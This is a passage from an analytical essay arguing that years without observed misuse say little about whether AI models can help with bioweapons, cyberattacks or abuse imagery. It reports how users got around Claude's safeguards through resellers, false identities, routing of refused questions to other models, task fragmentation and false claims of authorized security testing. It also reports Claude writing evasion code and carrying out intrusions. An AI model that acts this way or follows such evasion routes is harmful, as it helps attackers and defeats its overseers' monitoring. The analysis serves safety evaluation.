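START's researchers rely entirely on public sources. They have twice searched earlier years for events they had missed, partly because reports often appear late. Their counts also depend on what governments publish. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, and only two others from 1990 to 2024.

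States can hide much larger efforts. The Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Righetti cites an estimate that it cost $35 billion. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

### The GovAI model of lone attackers

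Righetti, who works at the AI policy research organization GovAI, wrote a report estimating what capability test results imply about deaths from one kind of attack. In this attack, up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, release an engineered virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Nobody has ever done this, so he could not calculate the rate from past cases. He broke the attack into stages and estimated each one from case studies, comparisons with other crimes, surveys and interviews.

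The first four estimates vary with education:

| Estimate without further help from AI | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles, such as police attention | 65% | 26% | 26% |
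| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

Righetti then assumes a 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic and about 2.5 million deaths if it does. Multiplying the stages gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.15%, or about one epidemic every 670 years. The median estimate from his simulations is 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000.

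He repeats the calculation for an AI system that enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a three-month laboratory trial and helps them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. He also assumes that the system would double the PhDs' success rate in the laboratory and make everyone else twice as likely to try. The number of people capable of an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, and the median rises to 14,000 deaths a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000.

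Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000 for the higher figure. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had worked independently. They also disagreed with each other so much that some of their ranges did not overlap.

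The number of people who would try is especially uncertain. Righetti started from a review of past cases, which found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. He adjusted the rate upward because he thought public records miss many attempts.

Even if his central estimates were exactly right, waiting for an epidemic would be far too slow a way to find out whether an AI system had passed the two tests. The expected number of epidemics would differ by only 0.009 a year between a system that had passed and one that had not. Ten years without an epidemic would give a likelihood ratio of 1.09 in favor of the less capable system, and it would take about 330 years without one to reach a ratio of 20.

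### What three quiet years show

The same problem appears with less pessimistic assumptions about how often people try. Suppose there are 0.2 serious attempts a year, or one every five years. This is three times the rate in the cases Righetti reviewed, but well below the 2.6 attempts a year that his inputs imply if unskilled people try as often as skilled people with the same education. Many of those 2.6 attempts would hardly be serious, though.

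Suppose also that 1% of attempts succeed without a model's help and 10% succeed with it. We should then expect 0.002 successful attacks a year if the model is harmless and 0.02 if it is dangerous. Over three years, these become 0.006 and 0.06, which give the likelihood ratio of about 1.06 calculated earlier. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was harmless should now put that chance at about 51%.

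| Years without a successful attack | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is harmless, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 61 | 3 | 75% |
| 122 | 9 | 90% |
| 164 | 19 | 95% |

No developer will keep a model in service for 61 years, let alone 164. The table also assumes that investigators notice every successful attack at once and connect it to the model. Correcting for attacks that are missed or discovered late would add more years.

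The argument is still weak under other assumptions. If the model also doubled the number of attempts, three years without a successful one would raise the probability that it was harmless from 50% to 53%. If the model raised the success rate to 50% instead of 10%, that probability would rise to 57%.

A single successful attack, by contrast, would be strong evidence that the model is dangerous. An attack within the three years would be about nine times more probable under the dangerous hypothesis than under the harmless one, so observing one would lower the probability that the model was harmless from 50% to about 10%. A developer relying on the clean record would therefore get strong evidence of danger only after the kind of attack that the safety case is supposed to prevent.

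A quiet period provides a little evidence of safety only because people may have tried to misuse the model and failed. If investigators knew that nobody had tried during the three years, the likelihood ratio would be 1, since both hypotheses predict the same number of attempts.

Preparation time makes the absence of attacks even weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic expects making a biological weapon to take months. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in at least one month of effort, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. But the forecasts he collected attribute 63% of successes by science graduates to people who persist for at least a year. If a typical successful attack takes a year to prepare, almost no attack completed in the first year after a model's release could have depended on it. Three years without an attack then count as two, and the likelihood ratio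 falls from 1.06 to 1.04.

Arrests can also come late. Righetti cites a study in which lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days, or more than five years, after their first preparations. Someone who began preparing when a model came out could still be at work long after the developer had replaced it.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of biological risk can accept all this and still make a good argument from the record. Successful attacks may be too rare to count, but attempts should be more common. If lack of knowledge was the main obstacle and language models removed it, more people should have tried by now. Some would have accidentally infected themselves, bought suspicious materials, or boasted to friends. Developers' safeguards cannot fully explain the absence of such cases, because people can also use open-weight models.

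The argument is strong if models would cause a wave of attempts. Suppose models raised the number of serious attempts from 0.2 to 2 a year, and half of all attempts became known. Over three years, we would expect to hear of 3 attempts with the wave and 0.3 without it. Hearing of none would give a likelihood ratio of about 15 against the wave, compared with 1.06 when we counted only successful attacks.

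The historical trend also favors the sceptics. Binder finds that events with ideological motives have generally declined since about 2000, and that the last year with more than ten was 2017. Transformer notes that the number of people with advanced biological training grew over roughly the same period. But START's data collection ended in June 2024, before Anthropic released any model with its stronger biological protections, so the database cannot show whether later, more capable models have changed the trend.

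The sceptics' argument also depends on how many attempts become public. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a toxin made from castor beans. Public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, about 3% of cases become public. If the same share of attempts in the supposed wave became public, we would expect to hear of 0.18 attempts in three years instead of 3, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 15 to 1.2. Serious attempts to make a virus may be easier to notice than an interest in ricin, but no one knows how much easier.

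Attacks may be rare mainly because few people want to carry them out. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." If motivation is the main limit, a model that made attacks much easier might lead to few extra attempts, but it would still be dangerous in the hands of the rare person who did want to attack. Sceptics can argue that the overall risk is low because so few people are motivated, but the lack of attacks is then much weaker evidence that models give little help.

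Motivation can also change suddenly. Righetti points out that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. But the COVID-19 pandemic did not seem to make al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, so seeing how much harm a virus can do does not necessarily inspire attacks.

### Written tests and laboratory skill

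Sceptics have better evidence in trials that measure whether models help people do laboratory work. Transformer describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five biology tasks. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had the internet without AI. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

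This supports the view that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also tested only novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers, such as a resentful virologist, whom AI might help finish a difficult project.

Written tests are more alarming. The nonprofit SecureBio designed a test of troubleshooting problems that virologists usually learn to solve through practice. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested that some knowledge seems to require years of practice only because people cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads. If so, a model could supply part of this tacit knowledge, the skill that people normally acquire by doing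 the work.

However, correct answers to individual questions are not enough to produce a working plan. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level expertise to write, with Claude Opus 4.6's help, a full protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the level of danger it was testing for.

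Sceptics had a reasonable case that models up to early 2026 had not removed every major obstacle. The evidence for this comes mainly from trials in which people attempted difficult tasks with a model's help, and the lack of attacks adds very little to it. It also applies only to the models in those trials. Anthropic has since said that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious person, and three years without attacks using weaker models would not be a reason to doubt that.

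Batalis contrasts biology with computer security, where researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed attacks. She counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to establish whether lack of knowledge is what holds people back.

### Whether lesser events can stand in for rare ones

Safety managers in industry face a similar shortage of disasters to learn from, and many count smaller accidents instead. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers often draw these ratios as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing small accidents would make large ones rarer too.

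Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records are lost, and that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. The BP refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Counting slips and falls was a poor way to measure the risk of an explosion. Heinrich's triangle is easier to defend when small and large accidents start the same way, such as when a driver runs a red light and only luck determines whether anyone is hurt.

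START's data give little support for a simple triangle of attacks. Binder found that the number of attacks did not rise and fall with the number of plots that the attackers abandoned or the authorities stopped. Attacks came in surges from particular groups, including Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The Islamic State's failed plots increased one to two years after its attacks did, so they would have been useless as an early warning. These figures are mostly about chemical weapons, but no comparable data exist for attempts to cause an epidemic.

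How much a clean record shows also depends on the type of weapon. Anthropic argues that attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to notice and respond. A clean record for small chemical attacks is therefore some evidence about the risk of a large campaign. An epidemic, however, could grow from one release, with no smaller attacks before it. Most lesser biological cases also involve toxins, and making a toxin such as ricin is not a small-scale version of making a contagious virus.

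Lesser events are more informative when they share some steps with a catastrophe. A failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus with a model's help would be much more relevant than a ricin plot. Even the ambiguous biological research that Anthropic found on Claude in 2026 may be relevant.

In the earlier example, an attempt fails 99% of the time if the model gives no help and 90% of the time if it does. Each known failure by someone who used the model therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of the harmless hypothesis. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 32 such failures with no successes, or about 160 years at one attempt every five years.

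A laboratory trial with a harmless organism could produce 32 attempts in a few months. If the participants were as skilled and determined as real attackers, and the task as hard as the real one, 32 failures would be as informative as those 160 years. Both conditions are hard to meet. Volunteers have less reason to persist than someone who wants to kill people, and a three-month trial would miss anyone who needed a year to succeed. Developers can partly make up for this by recruiting more skilled participants, running longer trials and removing the model's safeguards, none of which is possible with a deployment record.

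## Attackers who hide or use other models

The calculations so far assume that every case of a given kind is equally likely to be detected, but attackers can take steps to avoid detection. Some stay on a monitored service, where the provider can inspect use and ban accounts, and conceal who they are or what they want. Others move to a model with weaker safeguards, or to an open-weight model that they can run on their own computers. The provider may see no misuse in either case, but its model is still helping only the attackers who stay.

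Resellers complicate this distinction. A reseller obtains accounts with a provider and sells access to other people. These customers may never deal with the provider, but their requests still reach its model under someone else's name, so they count as hidden users when someone judges that model's record.

### Why an average detection share misleads

Suppose 90% of attackers are unskilled, and investigators notice 80% of their cases. The other 10% are skilled, and investigators notice only 5% of theirs. If each attacker is responsible for one case, investigators notice 72.5% of all cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05). After a year in which they notice none, the corrected rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/0.725, or about 4 cases. But for skilled attackers alone, the limit is 3/0.05, or 60 cases.

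The limit of 4 holds only if one case in ten is skilled, and an analyst rarely knows the proportion. If there are u unskilled and s skilled cases a year, a clean year rules out only combinations in which 0.8u + 0.05s is more than about 3. With twenty unskilled cases a year, a clean year would occur about once in nine million years, but with twenty skilled cases it would occur 37% of the time.

Studying known cases does not reveal what share of attackers are skilled. In this example, skilled attackers account for 10% of all cases, but less than 1% of those investigators find and about a third of those they miss. A company that looked only at the cases it had found would conclude that nearly all its attackers were amateurs.

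The average is even less useful if skilled attackers do more damage. If each case involving a skilled attacker does 20 times as much harm as one involving an unskilled attacker, investigators who notice 72.5% of the cases notice only 28% of the harm.

Better safeguards can also make an earlier estimate of the average detection share wrong. If they discourage 80 of every 90 unskilled attackers and none of the skilled ones, the two groups become equal in size, and the average falls from 72.5% to 42.5%. The monitoring is as good as before, but most of the attackers who are easiest to catch have gone. An analyst should therefore estimate the detection share separately for each group, and a developer should say which group its clean record covers.

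The figures in this example are invented, but there is evidence of such a gap. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often indicate an unsophisticated user. In one of its cases, a person linked to Iran used free accounts to build malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the same person broke the work into smaller pieces. Ordinary activity can also hide misuse. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the Russian drone-swarm group, eight were used only for routine freelance work.

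*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, describes a larger test in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models complied 17% of the time when users stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when users made the same requests but claimed to be doing research. The test didn't measure whether investigators would have noticed the requests later, but monitors that rely on a user's stated purpose probably have the same weakness.

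Anthropic reports that individuals now run hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier, and that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If models also help amateurs hide, the share of amateurs detected in the past will overstate the share detected now.

### What it means when attackers go elsewhere

Displacement occurs when attackers avoid one model because another is easier to misuse. It affects each claim about safety differently.

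| Claim | Does it follow if attackers used another model? |
|---|---|
| This deployment adds little harm | Yes, while the alternatives are about as useful to attackers and remain available. |
| The safeguards deter attackers | Yes, if attackers left because of the safeguards and not because of price or habit. |
| This model could not help them | No. They did not find out. |
| Publishing the weights would be safe | No. Attackers could then remove the safeguards that they had been avoiding. |

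When attackers use other models, fewer people test what this one can do, so a clean record is weaker evidence about its abilities. The earlier example had 3 expected detections for a dangerous model and 0.3 for a safe one, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 15. If nine out of ten attackers go elsewhere, the expected detections fall to 0.3 and 0.03, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

The claim that a deployment adds little harm is more defensible, but it requires comparing the deployed model with the models attackers would use instead. One model they might use is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop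 exploits. An attacker who switched to it would face fewer refusals but also get less help, so the stronger models could still add harm if their safeguards failed.

The advantage a closed model gives attackers also shrinks quickly as open-weight models catch up. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Publishing the weights of a leading closed model would give attackers open-weight access to its capabilities without that delay.

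Attackers who leave a monitored service may come back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Searching for these weaknesses on the closed models would be harder because their providers monitor use. Attackers may therefore be preparing elsewhere to misuse a service while its provider sees no misuse.

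Attackers can also use a monitored model to build something that then runs without it. Anthropic found a subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the subscriber stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the platform. Someone who judged Claude only by activity on Anthropic's service after the ban would miss the surveillance that Claude had helped make possible.

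### Anthropic's five biological cases

Both hiding and displacement appear in the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In each, scientists used Claude for research that had legitimate purposes but could also have helped develop biological weapons. According to Anthropic, the scientists got around controls meant to block users in regions it does not serve, and tried in other ways to hide the purpose of their work.

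The most elaborate case was the covert platform for life scientists, whose users reached Claude through a service with zero data retention. Its developers got their own access through gray-market resellers and accounts with false identities. Claude refused some of the users' requests, so the developers added a fallback that sent sensitive questions to another company's model.

The operator regained access within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026, and within weeks the developers were working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. They also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models and tested it to make sure questions Claude would refuse did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

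This makes blocked requests a less reliable measure of how many people are trying to misuse a model. Once the platform diverted sensitive questions to other companies' models, Anthropic's classifiers had fewer of them to block. A fall in blocked requests could then look like a loss of interest, even if the same scientists were asking as many questions as before. To tell the difference, Anthropic would need information from those companies.

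Another researcher used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, and stayed on these weak models because Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk work on its stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the weak models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model could have given. The case is evidence that the safeguards reduced the help available, but it does not show what the stronger models could have done without those safeguards.

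The safeguards had less effect in the other three cases. One reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers did not block this because the stated aim was to make a pathogen less harmful, although the same knowledge could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The last two cases were the projects on possible medicines or weapons. Both were state-supported, and a researcher on one of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of the compounds vague in progress reports.

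Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A scientist doing the same work in a country that Anthropic serves would not have broken those rules and might have escaped notice. The five cases may therefore be better evidence about foreign researchers who conceal their location than about skilled people in countries that Anthropic serves. The cases are also only examples, since Anthropic's 30-day search found many more research efforts at state institutions.

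The cases weaken the argument that attackers could use another model. These scientists took considerable trouble to reach Claude even though less guarded models were available, so they probably thought it offered something the others did not. The platform's developers were willing to use a competitor for the sensitive questions, so Claude may only have been better at routine tasks such as editing and coding. But routine help can still speed up dangerous work, and a record that counts only forbidden answers would not include it.

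Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. It concludes that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls to do work that could be used for good or ill. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the company does not know whether the work planned at a military institute was meant for weapons.

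Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, went further and described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published evidence supports Klein's more cautious reading. It shows secrecy and military connections, but scientists may hide their location just because the product is unavailable where they live.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, partly because identifying people who may have done nothing wrong could expose them to harm. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims that "cannot be verified", which is fair as far as the public is concerned. Weber and another outside expert read the report in advance,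 but that is not the same as checking the conversations behind it. The governments and AI companies that received Anthropic's findings on the platform are better placed to do that.

Someone who dismisses the five cases as unverifiable cannot consistently rely on the same Anthropic team's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. If anything, that statement is harder to check than the cases, since a competitor might at least confirm that the platform sent requests to its own model.

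### What silence about open-weight models shows

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that after releasing a model's weights, developers can no longer observe or trace how people use it. Some people use these models through hosting companies, which could monitor them, but an attacker can avoid this by running the model privately. A developer's report of seeing no misuse is therefore very weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe.

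Other people may still see the consequences. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The total covers at least 11 tools, so it does not show how many of the people involved used open-weight models. *Guardrails Under Test* also warns that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and cover only the cases that led to charges.

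Supporters of open release can still argue that its history is evidence that open-weight models are safe. Developers have published weights for years, anyone can modify them, and no known catastrophe has followed. In some ways this is better evidence about what models can do than the clean record of a monitored service, because safeguards cannot easily explain it. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that a search of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, turns up about 7,000 deliberately trained to lack safeguards. Attackers whom other services turn away can use these instead. Misuse of an open-weight model is usually hard to see, but people would notice a catastrophe even if they could not tell which model had contributed to it.

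Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, agree that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but reply that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, that is too strong, like the slogan about absence of evidence, but they have good reasons to think the evidence is weak. Models are improving quickly, and nobody systematically tracks misuse of open models, so people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

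Most of the years without a catastrophe also involved much weaker models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, so by early December they had been public for little more than four months. Even if people noticed every case immediately, a clean record over that time would rule out only rates above about 8 cases a year. Clean records for earlier models add little evidence, just as one for GPT-2 would, because those models were much weaker.

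Publishing a model's weights also requires stronger evidence than continuing to run a monitored service. A provider that discovers misuse of its service can ban the user, change the safeguards or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall published weights. People may also find new ways to use the weights long after their release. Four months without observed misuse might justify running the service for a fifth, but they are a poor basis for publishing the weights.

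The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that open-weight models may become dangerous but argues against trying to restrict them yet. It predicts that governments will act after a first, smaller disaster. It argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one will be enough to cause a panic. On this view, the absence of observed misuse is reassuring because smaller attacks would come before a catastrophe.

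The essay acknowledges the strong counterargument that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try in the interval between the two stages. If that interval lasts two years and there is one serious attempt every five years, the chance of no attempt is 67%. The essay replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts rose tenfold, the chance of no attempt would fall to 2%. The essay's argument therefore depends heavily on whether better models lead more people to try, which is also the main uncertainty in the sceptics' case about biological risk.

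The warning would also have to be recognizable. An attack that killed two people would not look AI-assisted unless investigators recovered the attacker's computer or the attacker confessed. The essay also answers that AI-assisted hacking will alarm governments even if biological attacks do not. This political prediction is plausible, but hacking would reveal little about how much the same models could help with a biological weapon.

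Predictions made in advance would make the absence of observed misuse more informative. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) contains nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen, but they can be tested only if one occurs. For years without observed misuse to count as evidence, supporters and critics of open release would also need to say how many attempts they expect by a given date, and how many of those they expect to hear about.

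Critics of open release do not necessarily want to ban it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But it is difficult to establish that a particular model has no dangerous capabilities. Skilled testers who remove its safeguards can provide direct evidence of whether it has any before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish it.

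### Abusive imagery as a visible harm

Some other misuse of open-weight models has been observed. *Harm without limits* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) reports that analysts at the foundation, a British organization that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

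The foundation calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for these offenders, because they run offline and nobody moderates what they produce. It has also found that offenders on some dark web forums warn one another not to use cloud-based models, which might keep records that could identify them, and that some forums ban members who try. A provider whose service these offenders avoid could have a nearly clean record for this crime, partly because of its monitoring. But that record would not show that its model was unable to produce such images, and the offenders would have no reason to avoid the model if they could download it.

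The foundation can see this misuse without a provider's logs because offenders share the images and it has legal permission to look for them. However, it believes that a substantial part of the material is on private devices and encrypted networks, which it cannot reach.

A nearly clean record can predict little about later misuse. Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 13 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, so actual production may not have risen 260-fold. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. The low figure for 2024 was therefore poor evidence that open video models were safe, because most offenders did not yet have capable ones.

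If analysts had searched just as hard in 2025 and found no AI-generated imagery, that would have been strong evidence that offenders were not using these models, because so many offenders share what they make. A person planning a biological attack has no reason to share anything, so the first visible sign might be a purchase, an accident or the attack itself.

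## Testing the argument on the AI-assisted intrusions of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic twice discovered that attackers had used Claude to carry out computer intrusions, not just to get advice or code. Nobody had observed such a case before the first discovery, or one on that scale before the second. The day before each discovery, a defender of the model could truthfully have cited the lack of observed cases as evidence of safety, but the discoveries showed that this evidence was weak.

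The claim has to be narrow because attackers were already using Claude for lesser kinds of hacking. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, recalls in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that in March 2025 attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to build malware and phishing messages.

### The extortion operation of mid-2025

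The first case involved a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). The attacker used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on a user's computer, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic counted at least 17 organizations potentially affected in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, broke into networks and copied data. It then analyzed the victims' finances to suggest ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The attacker's standing instructions to Claude described all this as authorized security testing.

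The Japan Times (2025) covered the case on August 28, the week Anthropic published it. But Anthropic later dated its findings to June, so the case was missing from the public record for about two months after the company knew of it. The June date is hard to reconcile with the August report, which places the 17 victims in "just the last month". That can't mean the month before publication if the operation ended in June. Either the attacker carried on after Anthropic first noticed, or the wording was out of date by August.

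Before June, nobody had observed an attacker running intrusions through Claude. That was misleading, because people were already misusing the model in serious ways that became known only with the August report. A Chinese hacking group had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. If that campaign had ended by the time Anthropic published the report, it must have begun by late November 2024. A British criminal had been advertising ransomware built with Claude since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. People on the forums where he advertised could see the ransomware for sale, but they couldn't see which model had helped write it.

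The safeguards had also stopped some misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic's automated systems banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending any requests. Part of the clean record was therefore genuine. But the bans did not stop the campaign, which outside researchers found went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

Anthropic's investigators found both GTG-2002 and the Vietnam campaign by actively looking for misuse, which the company calls "ad hoc threat hunting". Anthropic started building a classifier for this kind of activity and added a detection method to its routine enforcement only after these discoveries. A clean record from the first half of 2025 therefore depended heavily on where a few investigators had happened to look, and nobody could have estimated with any confidence what share of misuse was being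 detected.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a second, more ambitious operation, GTG-1002, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. It published a report on the operation on November 13.

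The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, for example to approve moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

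In sworn testimony that December, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. He also said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

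Anthropic caught GTG-1002 quickly by the standards of espionage. Mandiant found that spies stayed in victims' networks for a median of 122 days, whereas even the public learned of GTG-1002 within about ten weeks of its first activity. But this was a campaign that Anthropic detected, and any it missed would have lasted longer.

### Why the requests looked legitimate

Companies routinely pay security specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. These specialists scan systems, test passwords and look for flaws as criminals do, often with the same freely available tools. Unlike criminals, they have permission, but a model can't check that from the request itself.

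The attackers behind GTG-1002 exploited this by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also gave each copy of Claude only a fragment of the work, so that none of them saw the whole attack. Graham added that the group spread the fragments over many accounts and disguised where its traffic came from. A reviewer who opened one conversation might have found only a routine technical check.

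The combined activity was much harder to explain. At its peak, Claude was handling thousands of requests, often several per second, against many unrelated organizations, and it kept this up across sessions lasting days. Anthropic says the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection. According to Graham's testimony, one of the company's automated systems raised an alert that led to an immediate human investigation. These systems include cyber classifiers and pattern-matching rules of the kind security firms use to recognize malware.

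The speed that made Claude valuable to these attackers also helped Anthropic detect them. A group attacking two organizations slowly would have gained less from the model but been harder to detect. Catching GTG-1002 is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's ability to detect large, fast campaigns than of its ability to detect small, slow ones.

Simple measures of sophistication would not have singled the group out either. Anthropic later compared GTG-1002 with other banned users and found that the group had used 30 distinct attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group differed in how its software linked those techniques together.

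### What a careful person would have concluded the day before

Someone judging the record in mid-September 2025, the day before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, would have known about GTG-2002, so they would have been testing the claim that no state-backed group had used Claude to carry out most of an intrusion campaign. Anthropic's newest generation of models had then been public for about four months, since May.

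By the rule of three, four months with no observed campaigns rule out only rates above 9 campaigns a year, even if Anthropic notices every campaign immediately. If it instead detects 20% of campaigns with an average delay of six months, as assumed earlier for espionage, the delay reduces the four months to an effective length of about one month, and the low detection share helps raise the limit to about 170 a year. The clean record was therefore very weak evidence that the model was safe.

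One campaign in four months, or about three a year, fits easily within either limit. The method passes this test, but the test is easy because almost any outcome would fit within limits this loose. Anyone who took four quiet months as a sign that state hackers had no use for the model was wrong.

A careful person would also have looked at capability tests, which gave reason to doubt that the models were safe. Graham testified that two years earlier, models could not complete most basic hacking exercises, that by 2024 they did so reliably, and that in 2025 they had begun to beat people in some competitions. Anthropic reported that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in its evaluations. Both statements were made after the campaign, so they are weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast published beforehand would be. But outsiders had similar evidence. CyberScoop notes that earlier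 in 2025 an AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped the leaderboards of companies that pay for reports of software flaws. Researchers at New York University had also used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

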